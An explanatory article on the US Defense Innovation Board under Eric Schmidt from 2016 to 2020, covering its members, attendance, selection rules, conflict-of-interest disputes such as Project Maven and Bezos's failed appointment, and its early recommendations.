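# The members of the Defense Innovation Board under Eric Schmidt, 2016 to 2020

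## What was the Defense Innovation Board, and who sat on it?

The Defense Innovation Board was a panel of unpaid outside advisers to the US secretary of defense. Ash Carter, secretary from 2015 to 2017, announced it on March 2, 2016, and it was called the Defense Innovation Advisory Board for its first months. Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, chaired it until September 2020. Most of its members came from technology companies and universities, but the first members named also included a retired admiral, a biographer and the director of a planetarium. The board advised the Department of Defense on matters such as buying software and recruiting engineers. On October 31, 2019, it approved a set of ethics principles for military uses of artificial intelligence (AI).

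### An advisory committee and its limits

The board was a federal advisory committee, a panel of outside advisers that works under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 and can recommend but not decide. The act mainly requires openness. An agency must announce a committee's meetings, keep minutes and let the public into most sessions. Each committee also needs a charter, which sets its task, size and rules, and a designated federal officer, the government employee responsible for making sure it follows the law. The board's mandate ran for two years at a time, and the Department of Defense (2018) announced in April 2018 that it was renewing the charter.

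The Defense Innovation Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2020) include a transcript of its March 5, 2020, meeting in Austin, Texas, which shows the routine. Colleen Laughlin, the designated federal officer, opened the session, cited the public notice of February 17 and reported that the board had received fourteen written comments. The rules let members listen to public comments but not answer them. Laughlin also described the board as "discretionary", meaning that the department had chosen to create it without a statute requiring it.

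Members debated proposals at these meetings and then voted. On January 9, 2017, they passed their first recommendation, for a chief innovation officer, by nine votes to one, according to the board's minutes. The recommendation went to the secretary of defense, who was free to adopt it, change it or take no action.

Schmidt told the Austin audience that he and his colleagues "work for free as special government employees". Special government employees are outsiders whom the government appoints to serve part-time or temporarily, under federal ethics rules. The arrangement let members keep their ordinary jobs, and nearly all did.

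Carter wanted the board to be one of several links between the Pentagon and the technology industry. In 2015 he had opened the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental in Silicon Valley to get commercial technology to the armed forces faster. He announced most of the board's members on July 26, 2016, while opening the unit's second office, in Boston. At the board's first public meeting that October, he said he had been trying to get the Pentagon "to think outside our five-sided box" (Pellerin, 2016, *Defense Innovation Board Makes Interim Recommendations*). He said other countries were improving, and he wanted advice for himself and later secretaries on how to stay ahead of them.

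The task Carter set the board concerned the department's habits more than particular weapons. In the July speech, which the defense reporter Aaron Mehta quoted, he asked the board to support people in the department who were willing to "try new things, fail fast, and iterate". *Secretary Carter Names Additional Members of Defense Innovation Advisory Board* (2016), the official announcement carried in the Navy's technology magazine, CHIPS, compared the new board, which would advise on innovation, with the Defense Business Board, which already advised the department on business practice. The new board's mandate covered "organizational and cultural challenges" as well as technology, which helps to explain why it had seats for an organizational psychologist, a law professor and the biographer of Steve Jobs.

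### The fifteen names

The original plan gave Schmidt up to a dozen colleagues with experience leading large organizations, according to *Alphabet's Eric Schmidt Will School Pentagon on Innovation* (Reisinger, 2016). By July 26, 2016, Carter had named fourteen members besides Schmidt. He named Hoffman, Isaacson and McRaven first and the other eleven in July, though the July announcement gives the number of additions as nine and Mehta counted ten. The posts below are those that members held at the time, and most of the biographical detail comes from CHIPS.

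| Member | Post in July 2016 | Experience relevant to the board |
|---|---|---|
| Eric Schmidt (chair) | Executive chairman, Alphabet | Former chief executive of Google; author of *How Google Works* |
| Jeff Bezos | Chairman and chief executive, Amazon | Founder of Amazon and of Blue Origin, a space company then helping to develop an engine for military launches |
| Adam Grant | Professor, Wharton School | Organizational psychologist; wrote *Originals*, on how innovators champion new ideas |
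| Danny Hillis | Co-founder, Applied Invention | Pioneer of supercomputing; co-founder of Thinking Machines; former research head at Walt Disney Imagineering |
| Reid Hoffman | Executive chairman, LinkedIn; partner, Greylock Partners | Co-founder of LinkedIn; former PayPal executive; co-author of two books on careers and managing talent |
| Walter Isaacson | President, Aspen Institute | Biographer of Jobs, Einstein and Franklin; former chairman of CNN and editor of *Time* |
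| Eric Lander | President, Broad Institute of MIT and Harvard | Geneticist and a leader of the Human Genome Project; co-chair of the president's science advisory council |
| Marne Levine | Chief operating officer, Instagram | Former head of public policy at Facebook; former chief of staff of the White House's National Economic Council |
| J. Michael McQuade | Senior vice president for science and technology, United Technologies | Physicist; oversaw research for an aerospace and building-systems company; earlier at 3M and Eastman Kodak |
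| William McRaven | Chancellor, University of Texas System | Retired four-star admiral; led US Special Operations Command from 2011 to 2014 |
| Milo Medin | Vice president of access services, Google | Ran development of Google's Fiber network; built early internet links at NASA; co-founded the broadband company Excite@Home |
| Richard Murray | Professor, California Institute of Technology | Engineer who studies the control of networked and autonomous systems |
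| Jennifer Pahlka | Founder, Code for America | Former US deputy chief technology officer; helped found the US Digital Service |
| Cass Sunstein | Professor, Harvard Law School | Headed the White House office that reviews regulations, 2009 to 2012; co-author of *Nudge* |
| Neil deGrasse Tyson | Director, Hayden Planetarium | Astrophysicist; host of the television series *Cosmos* and the podcast *StarTalk* |

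Six of the fifteen members worked at technology companies or invested in them: Schmidt, Bezos, Hillis, Hoffman, Levine and Medin. Four held posts at universities or research institutes: Grant, Lander, Murray and Sunstein. The other five had more varied backgrounds. McQuade came from an industrial manufacturer, Pahlka from a nonprofit that helps state and local governments with technology, Isaacson from a policy institute after a career in journalism and publishing, and Tyson from a museum and science broadcasting. McRaven was the only career military officer, although by 2016 he was running a university system with 221,000 students. Levine and Pahlka were the only women.

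A count by employer understates the group's ties to government. Levine, Pahlka and Sunstein had all worked in White House offices, Medin had spent part of his career at NASA and at a national laboratory, and Lander was advising the president on science at the time. With McRaven, six members already knew some part of the federal government from the inside. Few members had the same inside knowledge of the defense industry. Mehta pointed out that United Technologies was the only traditional defense contractor represented, while Google had two members, Schmidt and Medin.

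CHIPS noted that appointments would become final only after an "onboarding" process, and Bezos never completed his.

### Who came to the meetings

The board held sixteen public sessions up to September 15, 2020, by its own count. The tally below uses the attendance lists from eight of those sessions: January 2017, April 2017, July 2017, January 2018, July 2019, October 2019, March 2020 and September 2020. It counts people who joined by telephone or online as present.

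| Member | Lists with the name, of eight | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidt, McQuade, Pahlka | 8 | Present every time |
| Medin | 7 | Missing in March 2020 |
| Murray | 7 | Missing in January 2017 |
| Tyson | 6 | Missing in July 2017 and January 2018 |
| Grant | 5 | Missing in April 2017, July 2019 and March 2020 |
| Lander | 5 | Missing in July 2019, October 2019 and September 2020 |
| Levine | 5 | Missing in July 2017, July 2019 and October 2019 |
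| Hillis | 3 | Present from October 2019 on, always remotely |
| Isaacson | 2 | Present in April and July 2017 |
| McRaven | 2 | Present in January and April 2017; resigned in 2018 |
| Sunstein | 1 | Present in January 2017 |
| Hoffman, Bezos | 0 | |

Schmidt, McQuade, Pahlka, Medin and Murray stand out as regulars. All five had worked on building or managing technical systems, and only Schmidt, the chairman, was famous outside his own field. When the list of members came out, Mehta called Bezos and Tyson its biggest names and McQuade a less flashy one. McQuade appeared on every attendance list and Bezos on none, but Tyson attended six of the eight sessions, more than Grant, Lander or Levine.

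The regulars also had formal roles between meetings. By July 2017 the board had divided some of its work among subcommittees, with Murray and McQuade jointly leading the one on science and technology. Grant played a leading role early on in the subcommittee on workforce, behavior and culture, and Pahlka later became its co-chair.

Much of the board's work took place out of public view, so the zeros and ones do not prove that members were idle. Before the first public meeting, members had already visited an air base in Nevada, ships in San Diego and several military headquarters. Ferdinando reports in *Defense Innovation Board Approves Recommendations at Quarterly Meeting* that they also met behind closed doors at the Pentagon on the day of the January 2018 session. Lander is the clearest case of a member who was working on a board project despite being absent from a public meeting. The July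 2019 minutes do not list him as present, yet in that session Medin named him as the leader of a project to digitize the military's large collection of tissue samples.

The lists also contain errors. The September 2020 minutes don't list Kurt DelBene, a Microsoft executive who had joined the board by then, among the members present, but they record his remarks a few paragraphs later. The minutes also number both the July 2017 and the January 2018 meetings as the fourth. A difference of one session between two members therefore means little. The gap between eight sessions and zero is harder to explain as clerical error. The lists show no public role for Hoffman, though he may have contributed in private.

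The tally also has an eighteen-month gap, between January 2018 and July 2019. Photographs from a meeting on March 21, 2019 fill a little of it. One caption in Ferdinando (2019), *Defense Innovation Board Meets in Quarterly Meeting*, names Schmidt, McQuade, Tyson and a newcomer, Mark Sirangelo. A second Ferdinando photograph shows Lander speaking.

### Departures and arrivals

Sunstein was the first working member to leave. He took part in the January 2017 session but is missing from the next three lists. Ferdinando's article of January 2018 names thirteen current members, and neither Sunstein nor Bezos is among them. Sunstein must have left during that year, but neither the article nor the minutes give a date or reason. The board could have up to twenty members at that point, so the department had room to replace him and add others.

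McRaven's exit drew far more attention. On August 16, 2018, he published an open letter to President Trump in the *Washington Post*, condemning Trump's decision to revoke the security clearance of John Brennan, a former CIA director. Four days later, McRaven resigned from the board. Defense News' *McRaven, former SOCOM head, resigns from Pentagon board following Trump criticism* (2018) broke the news on September 13. Pentagon spokesperson Heather Babb confirmed to CNN (2018) that the resignation took effect on August 20 and thanked him for his service.

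Babb gave no reason in the statement. The timing makes a link with the letter likely, but it is unclear whether McRaven felt unable to serve an administration he had just denounced or was asked to go. Defense News, in a passage reposted by Hot Air (2018), counted him as the third of the originally announced members to drop off, which fits with Bezos and Sunstein being the first two. His departure left the board without its only career officer.

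The department added at least four people between 2018 and mid-2019. Sirangelo joined in 2018, according to ExecutiveGov's *Mark Sirangelo Succeeds Eric Schmidt as Defense Innovation Board Chair* (2020). He had run the space systems division of Sierra Nevada Corporation, an aerospace and defense company, and had moved to the University of Colorado. Missy Cummings was a member by March 21, 2019, the date of a photograph in Ferdinando (2019), *Defense Innovation Board Holds Quarterly Meeting*, that shows her speaking. She directed a laboratory on humans and autonomy at Duke University and had been a Navy fighter pilot, so the board again had a member with military experience. Daniela Rus, who headed the computer science and AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and DelBene, who worked on corporate strategy at Microsoft, appear in the minutes by July 2019.

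In 2016 the board had members who understood software, networks and autonomous machines, but none of the official biographies described a member mainly as an AI researcher. Rus and Cummings, two professors whose daily work was AI and autonomous systems, joined shortly before the board voted on its AI ethics principles on October 31, 2019. Four of the twelve members listed as present for that vote were not on the 2016 list. The number of women on the board rose from two to four.

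Some of the original members had changed jobs by March 2020, when Schmidt introduced his colleagues in Austin. McQuade was in charge of research at Carnegie Mellon University, so the board's link to a traditional defense contractor was now through his former job. Levine had moved from Instagram to its parent company, Facebook, where she ran global partnerships.

Schmidt's term ended at the online meeting of September 15, 2020. ExecutiveGov reported that he, Hoffman, Isaacson and several others had completed four-year terms, which is the only reason anyone gave in public. Schmidt, Hoffman, Isaacson and McRaven were the four members Carter had named before July 2016. Sirangelo took over that day as the "DOD-appointed chair", according to FedScoop, a news site on government technology. Drew Endy, a Stanford professor and president of the BioBricks Foundation, joined at the same meeting. Eight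 of the fifteen people from the 2016 list, besides Schmidt, took part.

In early 2021 the new secretary of defense, Lloyd Austin, suspended the work of all the Pentagon's advisory boards after the outgoing administration had placed Trump loyalists on many of them (Defense One, 2022). The Defense Innovation Board met again in October 2022 with new members under Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, and Hoffman returned to it. In 2026 the department merged it with the older Defense Science Board to form the Science, Technology, and Innovation Board.

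## How were the members chosen, and how were their business ties handled?

Carter chose Schmidt to lead the board before the department had written any rules for it, asking him at the World Economic Forum in Davos in early 2016. In The New York Times' *‘I Could Solve Most of Your Problems’* (2020), Schmidt said he first declined because he was busy and had no military background. He said Carter persuaded him by arguing that the armed forces had fallen behind companies such as Google and Facebook in software and AI. Carter did not respond to the newspaper, so this account comes only from Schmidt.

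Cook (2016) announced on March 2, in *Statement by Pentagon Press Secretary Peter Cook*, that Carter and Schmidt would jointly select the other members. Schmidt told reporters that he had a list of possible members but had not yet contacted them, according to NDTV's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt to Head New Pentagon Innovation Board*. Neither account shows how many of the eventual members came from that list.

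### The written procedure

The formal rules came six weeks later, on April 15, in a charter and a membership balance plan, the document in which a department sets out what kinds of people a committee needs and how it will find and approve them. The Department of Defense's *Membership Balance Plan* had five steps:

1. **Names.** The secretary, the deputy secretary, current board members, the designated federal officer and the staff of the deputy chief management officer, who oversaw the department's business operations, could all suggest candidates. Staff could also sound out other people in the department, in consultation with its lawyers and its White House liaison.
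2. **Legal review.** The general counsel's office and the official who managed the department's advisory committees checked the list against federal rules, the charter and the plan.
3. **Approval.** The deputy chief management officer took the names to the secretary or deputy secretary. Only those two could authorize an appointment.
4. **Paperwork.** Candidates filled in the appointment forms and met the requirements of the Office of Government Ethics, which sets conduct rules for the executive branch. The deputy chief management officer then certified the appointment.
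5. **Term.** Members served for one to four years, and the department had to renew each appointment every year. Nobody could serve more than two terms in a row without special permission.

The plan did not provide for public nominations or give Schmidt the power to select members. As a current member, however, he could nominate people, so he and Carter could work from a shared list without breaking the rules. Under the two-term limit, Schmidt was eligible for a second term in September 2020, so the end of his first term does not by itself explain why he left.

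### The three qualifications

The department wanted people with some or all of three qualifications: sound judgment in leading large, complex private organizations, success in bringing new technology into a large organization's operations, and success in developing new technology concepts. Officials entered "N/A" under "Other Balance Factors".

These criteria favor executives, technology managers and inventors. They do not call for knowledge of the law of war, arms control, human rights, military service or defense contracting. But Carter cannot have applied them strictly, because he appointed Sunstein, Grant and Tyson, who fit them only loosely. He could likewise have appointed a specialist in the law of war.

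The omission was easy to defend in 2016, because the plan called for a fair balance of viewpoints in light of the board's functions, which were organization, business methods and uses of technology. Cook had also announced that the board would not discuss military operations or strategy. The omission became harder to defend once the board took up the ethics of AI in war. The secretary could change the membership to suit new work, and Rus and Cummings, who joined before the 2019 vote, added more technical expertise. The Department of Defense's *Charter* of April 2020 included a fourth qualification, a distinguished record as an academic or researcher, but did not specify a field.

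Carter's July 2016 announcement had filled all fifteen seats that the original plan allowed. On August 15 the department raised the limit to twenty in a revised *Membership Balance Plan*, which kept the same three qualifications and the same "N/A". The revision also gave non-voting seats to the chairs of the department's business, policy and science boards. The rules barred these chairs from the board's deliberations, where they might otherwise have added experience in thinking about strategy and weapons. The minutes for April and July 2017 list none of them as present.

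Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, later criticized the makeup of the Defense Department's advisory boards in general. She urged Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin to appoint members who differed in professional experience and ideology as well as in race, gender and age (Warren 2021).

### The rules on conflicts of interest

Members were supposed to speak for themselves. The Department of Defense did not use "representative" members, who sit on a committee on behalf of a company or interest group, and its April 2016 *Charter* called for advice "free from conflict of interest".

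Criminal law barred members, as special government employees, from taking part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter that affected their own finances. In a letter to Austin about Schmidt's business ties, Warren (2022) gave the penalties as up to five years in prison or a civil fine of up to $110,107 for each violation. The department also required committee members to sign a statement disqualifying themselves from matters that might affect the interests they had disclosed.

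This rule applies only to a "particular matter," which in federal ethics law includes things like a contract, or a decision aimed at specific companies or a narrow industry, but usually not broad policy. A member from a company that sold cloud computing (computing power rented over the internet) was much less likely to break the rule by urging the whole department to use more of it than by discussing one unit's contract.

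The designated federal officer handled day-to-day enforcement and had to call every meeting, approve its agenda and stay until the end. Roma Laster, a former Marine who had been a military police officer in Somalia, held the post in April 2017, according to the board's minutes. In 2016 the department estimated that running the board would take the equivalent of one full-time employee, and by 2020 the estimate was seven.

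### Jeff Bezos's failed appointment

GeekWire reported that Carter named Bezos to the board in July 2016 and counted him among "the most innovative minds in America". Bezos already had a commercial interest in the Defense Department. That April he had told GeekWire he was "very excited" about the prospect of defense missions for Blue Origin, and Amazon was the largest seller of cloud computing.

*How Amazon and Silicon Valley Seduced the Pentagon* (Bandler, Tsui and Burke, 2019), a joint investigation by ProPublica and *Fortune*, gives the fullest account of what followed, relying on six people familiar with the episode. A year after the announcement, Bezos had still not completed the background check for a security clearance, but department employees arranged for James Mattis, Carter's successor as secretary, to swear him in at Amazon's headquarters. On August 8, 2017, Laster emailed Mattis's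 chief of staff to warn him about the missing clearance. She also objected that secretaries of defense do not hold swearing-in events. Senior officials feared that the ceremony would look like a favor to Bezos, whom President Trump openly disliked, and the department cancelled it only hours beforehand.

Mattis visited Amazon anyway. He and Bezos talked for about an hour, and the company's executives then argued for moving the department's data to Amazon's cloud, according to three people who attended. The Social Science Research Council's *Everybody Immediately Knew That It Was for Amazon*, summarizing a *Vanity Fair* article, notes that Amazon has insisted the two men did not discuss the cloud bid during the visit. Both accounts could be true, since the department did not publish a draft of the bid until March 2018 and the executives could have promoted Amazon's cloud without mentioning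 a bid.

The explanations for Bezos's absence are hard to reconcile. An Amazon spokesperson told Bandler and colleagues that the company had heard Bezos needed no clearance and had supplied all the information requested. In 2018 a department spokesperson had cited the board's travel schedule and the "security, legal, and ethical obligations" of membership, according to FedScoop's *Bezos was up for a Defense Innovation Board spot*. A year later another spokesperson, Elissa Smith, told GeekWire that Bezos's choice about a clearance was "a personal matter" and that he was not nominated for "a variety of reasons". FedScoop also quoted an unnamed source as saying that Bezos wanted to join but, as the owner of a major news organization, did not want a clearance.

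The membership balance plan did not require Bezos to hold a security clearance. Smith said that the department required clearances when it asked a committee for advice on classified issues, but that not every member of every committee had to hold one. The Defense Innovation Board clearly did some classified work, so without a clearance Bezos could have joined only part of the board's work. At its public session in April 2017, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan told members that he would go into more detail on a proposal in a classified briefing later that day.

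### The dispute over Schmidt's access

Laster's other dispute was with Schmidt, whose company also sold cloud services, through Google.

Officials and critics agree that board members could go almost anywhere in the department, but disagree about whether Mattis had loosened the rules. Three people told Bandler and colleagues that under Carter, the secretary's chief of staff had to approve each stop of every trip Schmidt made. They said Mattis then let the board travel freely and talk to anyone about all but the most secret programs. The department replied that Schmidt's privileges were "no more and no less" than under Carter. Dana White, speaking for Mattis, said that all members needed full access to do their job and that Mattis had insisted on it.

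Laster asked how to carry out Mattis's directive because she worried that it could expose the department to accusations of giving some vendors an unfair edge. Bandler and colleagues counted three members who worked directly or indirectly for Google and two for United Technologies, but didn't name them all. The 2016 list places Schmidt and Medin at Google and McQuade at United Technologies, so the other two ties were probably less direct.

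She also wrote a memo about a briefing at which Schmidt asked which company provided the cloud service for a data project. When the briefer said Amazon, Schmidt asked whether they had considered other providers. Laster flagged that question as a "point of concern". An engineer might ask it out of habit, but because Schmidt chaired a competing provider, it could also sound like a hint to a customer. The memo does not show whether he meant it that way.

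The main source for what happened next is Laster's own grievance. She alleged that Schmidt threatened to go over her head to Mattis, and that her superiors told her to stand down and never speak to Schmidt again. She also alleged that her boss told her Schmidt "was a billionaire and would never accept pushback, warnings or limits". The department denied the grievance.

Laster lost her post with the board in November 2017 but kept a job in the department. One former official told Bandler and colleagues that she lost the post because she insisted on following the rules. The New York Times, relying on Joshua Marcuse, the board's former executive director, dated her complaint about Schmidt to 2016. Mattis did not take office until January 2017, so either Marcuse had the year wrong or she had made an earlier complaint than the one about the travel directive.

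Schmidt's defenders saw the episode as bureaucratic obstruction, and one from Silicon Valley called it a "textbook example" of officials using rules to slow down change. Marcuse said that Schmidt had been "scrupulous and diligent" about conflicts, though Marcuse worked at Google by then. Michael Bayer, who had worked with Laster while chairing another Pentagon advisory board, praised her "extraordinary character" and said she was trying to make sure the board did the right thing.

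The practical argument for wide access is that outsiders learned things on their visits that formal briefings might have missed. Schmidt told Congress about a sailor on a minesweeper who was delighted that his computer had just been upgraded to Windows XP, an operating system from 2001. Schmidt could find no one in the chain of command able to fix the problem, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Promoting DOD's Culture of Innovation* (2019), the record of an April 2018 hearing. By then the board had visited more than 100 sites. This is a good reason to let advisers onto ships and bases, but a weaker one for stopping an ethics official from asking how vendors on the board should behave on those visits.

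### Google and Project Maven

The most serious suspicion about Schmidt concerns Project Maven, a Defense Department effort to analyze drone video with image-recognition software. In 2016 he and other board members visited the drone operations center at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, where dozens of people were watching video feeds. One of the visitors said that software could do most of that work faster and more accurately. Just over a year later, Google won a $17 million subcontract on Maven.

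No one disputes the visit or the subcontract, but no one has produced evidence that the visit led to the subcontract. A person close to the board told Bandler and colleagues that Schmidt had not known of Google's involvement. Schmidt told The New York Times that he had encouraged the department to pursue Maven but had no part in its choice of Google. He also said that he stayed out of discussions of the project because of the conflict rules. He could have supported the idea early and withdrawn once Google was involved, but the article gives no date for a withdrawal.

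According to the Defense Innovation Board's minutes of April 4, 2017, Shanahan, who later led Maven, proposed using software on video from small drones and having something working within six months to a year. The minutes do not mention Maven by name, but the plan closely resembles it. Schmidt and Medin were both present, and Schmidt remarked that the volume of data Shanahan had called overwhelming would be manageable in the private sector. The session was open and 89 people attended, so Google's rivals could have heard all of this, but the classified briefing that followed was not open to them.

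The board's broader advice raised a milder version of the same issue. In July 2017 Schmidt asked whether a proposal on sharing data across the department required cloud computing, and McQuade answered that a large system eventually would. Members approved the proposal unanimously, and the Defense Innovation Board's minutes record no recusal. Advice that general was probably lawful even from an executive of a cloud company, but critics were uneasy because Google still stood to gain from it.

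Schmidt's roles were hard to separate, even when people tried. In *Statement of Dr. Eric Schmidt*, written for the April 2018 hearing, Schmidt (2018) said he was testifying as an interested citizen, not as the board's chairman or an Alphabet director. But the committee's chairman, Mac Thornberry, then introduced him as appearing only in his capacity with the board.

### Schmidt's investments and Senator Warren's letter

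Schmidt left Alphabet's board of directors in June 2019. In May 2020, while he chaired the Defense Innovation Board, he still held $5.3 billion in Alphabet shares and advised the company for a dollar a year, according to The New York Times. He had also invested millions of dollars in more than half a dozen defense start-ups.

The chief executive of one of them, Rebellion Defense, was Chris Lynch, who had run the Defense Digital Service, the department's in-house team of software engineers. He had also spoken at the board's April 2017 meeting. Schmidt invested in Rebellion Defense about a month after leaving Alphabet's board, and he also became a director of Rebellion Defense. Lynch said that Schmidt advised the company only on hiring and growth, and Schmidt said that he had not urged the department to buy from it.

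Warren raised these investments in her December 13, 2022, letter to Austin. Drawing on press reports, she wrote that the Air Force had selected Rebellion for contracts with a ceiling of $950 million. She also cited Duality Technologies, which Schmidt's venture firm had funded and which won contracts from the department's research agency. But much of her case concerned Schmidt's other post as chairman of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a separate panel that advised Congress and the president. The commission called for $32 billion a year in federal AI research, and Duality won its contracts while Schmidt led it. Warren described an "appearance" of profiteering but did not identify any Defense Innovation Board vote or recommendation that broke the law.

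Warren's ten questions show how little outsiders could check about the department's handling of conflicts of interest. She asked whether Schmidt or other members had received waivers from the ethics rules, whether the department had required anyone to sell investments or step aside from a discussion, and whether it had received complaints besides Laster's. She requested answers by January 17, 2023. That July, the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2023) listed the letter among her earlier efforts without mentioning a reply, and none appears to have become public since.

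### The rules for the successor board

The 2026 successor, the Science, Technology, and Innovation Board, has tighter rules on business ties and much the same approach to balance. The Department of War's *Science, Technology and Innovation Board Charter* and its membership plan, both dated February 25, 2026, mention financial disclosure and ethics training. They also bar the board from advising on individual purchases or taking up any matter that would involve members in procurement. The older board's first charter lacked this clause, but the 2020 version had it. The department now asks the board's staff and senior officials to suggest candidates. It no longer asks current members, who could suggest candidates when Schmidt was on the board.

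The new board can have up to forty members, all "eminent authorities" in science, technology, innovation or related subjects. The Department of War has named 33, eight of whom are listed with retired military ranks, compared with one career officer on the 2016 list. The entry under "Other Balance Factors" is still "N/A".

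## How did the members' experience show in the first recommendations?

According to Pellerin, Carter said at the board's first public meeting, on October 5, 2016, that its early recommendations came from "initial fact-finding" at military sites and from what members knew from their careers outside the department. Over the next nine months, members drew on both, often in the same sentence, by comparing a problem they had seen on a base with one they knew from work.

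### The field visits and the October list

Members spent the summer visiting bases, ships and headquarters, including Fort Bragg in North Carolina. Schmidt also spent two days traveling with Carter to learn about the nuclear forces, according to Federal Times. He called this the board's "user research phase", the software industry's term for watching customers at work before designing anything.

Members then offered eleven interim recommendations, most of which concerned software, the people who write it, or the rules that slow them down. The Defense Innovation Board's *Fact Sheet on Recommendations for the Public Meeting on January 9, 2017* (2017) lists all eleven, and two ideas that came directly from members' own fields are not among them. McRaven, whose old command was known for fielding equipment quickly, wanted other commanders to be able to buy small technology projects themselves.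 Lander was interested in biological technologies.

The travel continued after the meeting. The Department of Defense's *Defense Innovation Board; Notice of Federal Advisory Committee Meeting* (2016) announced a closed meeting from October 17 to 21 at bases in US Central Command's region, which covers the Middle East. By January members had also visited Bagram air base in Afghanistan, an aircraft carrier, Pacific Command, and Army and Air Force research laboratories.

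### Who argued for what in January 2017

Ten members met at the Pentagon on January 9, 2017, to debate and vote on the list. Marcuse, the executive director, read out the proposals, and members discussed them one by one. The table shows who spoke first on each proposal, according to the Defense Innovation Board's minutes, and who had presented the same idea in October, if Federal Times named the presenter.

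| Proposal | October 2016 | January 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Appoint a chief innovation officer | Sunstein | Schmidt |
| 2. Create a career track for software specialists | Levine | Pahlka |
| 3. Encourage experiments | | Levine |
| 4. Test weapons regularly for software weaknesses | Medin | Medin |
| 5. Set up a center for AI and machine learning | McQuade | Lander |
| 6. Make more use of waivers from purchasing rules | | Sunstein |
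| 7. Invest more in the department's small, fast-moving units | | McRaven |
| 8. Get access to source code | Medin | Medin |
| 9. Put programmers in each major command | Hoffman | Tyson |
| 10. Make computing power and bandwidth plentiful | | McQuade |
| 11. Reward people who cut red tape | | Grant |

The first proposal passed by nine votes to one, and the other ten passed unanimously. The minutes do not name the member who voted no. According to the October column, Hoffman had a public role that the attendance lists from later meetings do not show.

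### Careers, failure and red tape

The chief innovation officer was supposed to connect people with new ideas across the department and run contests and training for them. Tyson thought a high-ranking appointment would have symbolic value, and McRaven said support from the top would speed up change. Pahlka was more cautious. She had watched state and local governments create such posts, and she said how well this one worked would depend heavily on its budget and its authority to change rules. Her caution doesn't show that she was the dissenter, because she did not say the idea couldn't work.

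Pahlka was the advocate for software careers. The armed forces gave doctors and lawyers their own career tracks, and she wanted one for programmers and for the designers and product managers who work with them. People the board had met said that the lack of such a track made it harder to recruit and keep developers. Schmidt remembered a young cybersecurity expert who expected to rotate into different work within a year.

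Grant, an organizational psychologist, warned against too much specialization. He said that after two or three years in one area, people find it harder to see the assumptions they used to question, so they should keep rotating within their specialty. McRaven knew a similar practice from the military, where officers can serve a tour of duty outside their usual work, and he suggested that software specialists spend two or three years in industry.

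Levine based her case for experimentation on practices at "her organizations", presumably Instagram and Facebook. Posters there read "fail harder" and "done is better than perfect". Teams built several solutions to a problem and learned from each, and she credited this approach with core advances in image processing. She accepted that some military situations don't allow experiments, but said those situations shouldn't set the rule for everything else.

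Lander supported the proposal but wondered how anyone could praise failure in an institution where people naturally say that failure is not an option. Sunstein worried that the proposal was ambiguous, and cited a book arguing that attempts to change a culture often fail because the instructions are unclear, even when nobody resists them. Grant said that in airline crews and hospital teams, where errors can also be catastrophic, people feel safe raising ideas when their leader admits vulnerability early on. That answers part of Lander's question, since a crew can speak up more freely without taking more risks in flight. Schmidt asked Grant to make the wording more precise, the only rewrite request recorded in the January minutes.

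Grant also argued for cutting red tape. He distinguished coercive bureaucracies, which alienate people, from enabling ones, whose rules make clear what to do and when. His example was Dow Chemical, which asked employees for ways to save energy and reduce waste, set guidelines on time and cost, and paid small cash prizes. By his account, 575 ideas saved the company an average of $110 million a year, and most came from people whose jobs did not involve innovation.

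### Software, AI and purchasing rules

Medin took the lead on both proposals about software security. He said that engineers had designed some weapons systems to work in isolation, and that once the military connected them to networks, only firewalls protected them from newer threats. He wanted experts from the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command to try to break into weapons systems throughout their service lives. Fixing any weaknesses they found would require the source code, the text that programmers write and edit, so the board proposed that the department get it for every system built specially for the military.

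Tyson asked whether the department could realistically understand and alter a private company's code. Medin answered that the department needed to be able to change the code where necessary, even without understanding every part, so that it would not depend on the original vendor for each small repair. In October he had told reporters that he wanted access to the software, not ownership, a distinction that mattered to contractors.

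Lander, a geneticist, and Tyson, an astrophysicist, made most of the case for an AI center. Lander said that neglecting AI would be like failing to build up expertise in nuclear weapons from the 1930s on. Tyson pointed out that companies had built the machines that beat champions at chess and the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and said that it would be dangerous for the military to fall behind. Both men relied more on general knowledge than on their own research. Lander and Schmidt drew a more specific argument from the field visits, describing troops doing work, such as watching for things to happen, that computers could do better.

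Sunstein's proposal was more closely connected to his earlier work reviewing regulations at the White House. He argued that purchasing law was less rigid than officials' habits in applying it. The law already allowed waivers and exemptions from many procedures, and officials could move faster by using them more often. Pahlka replied that officials would not use them more until the department's culture allowed them to take the risk, and McRaven added that an exemption was useless without money to spend.

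McQuade wanted developers to stop worrying about where their computing power would come from. He partly blamed the lack of modern computing for more than 600 unfilled technology jobs. Schmidt gave the example of email inboxes so small that employees spent a lot of time deleting messages.

### The argument over pooling military data

The fact sheet also contained a twelfth, interim proposal for a "principal storage platform for all or most DoD data". Members debated it on April 4, 2017, after officials had briefed them. The officials disagreed about the basic problem, according to the Defense Innovation Board's minutes. Bess Dopkeen, a cost analyst, said the department had never collected the wealth of data people assumed it had, at least in purchasing. Brigadier General Chance Saltzman of the Air Force said the data existed but nobody pulled it together in time to be useful.

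Lander asked how the department would keep an adversary out of what would become a "one-stop shop" for its most important insights. Tyson recalled the burning of the Library of Alexandria and asked what would happen if all the data were lost at once.

Medin thought they had the risk backwards. He said a central system can control who opens what and log every visit, and the logs help catch intruders. Encryption and splitting the data among several locations make it harder to steal. Lander agreed and said that in medicine, individual laboratories often have much weaker security than large cloud services. Isaacson agreed too, but said that moving data to the cloud would not make it safe without such controls. Schmidt explained that he meant reducing thousands of data centers to hundreds, with backups, rather than building one giant store.

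McRaven raised a different doubt when McQuade asked how he would put a data strategy into practice. He said troops would first have to believe it helped them. In Iraq and Afghanistan, he said, tools that were supposed to predict the next roadside bomb had never worked, but talking to village elders had produced information that saved lives. This is one commander's recollection, and the minutes contain no test results, but no other member present had the background to offer it. McQuade asked whether savings of 10 to 15 percent in logistics and other costs would count as a benefit. McRaven said they would, and McQuade then suggested starting where data could help most, with the analysis of surveillance images.

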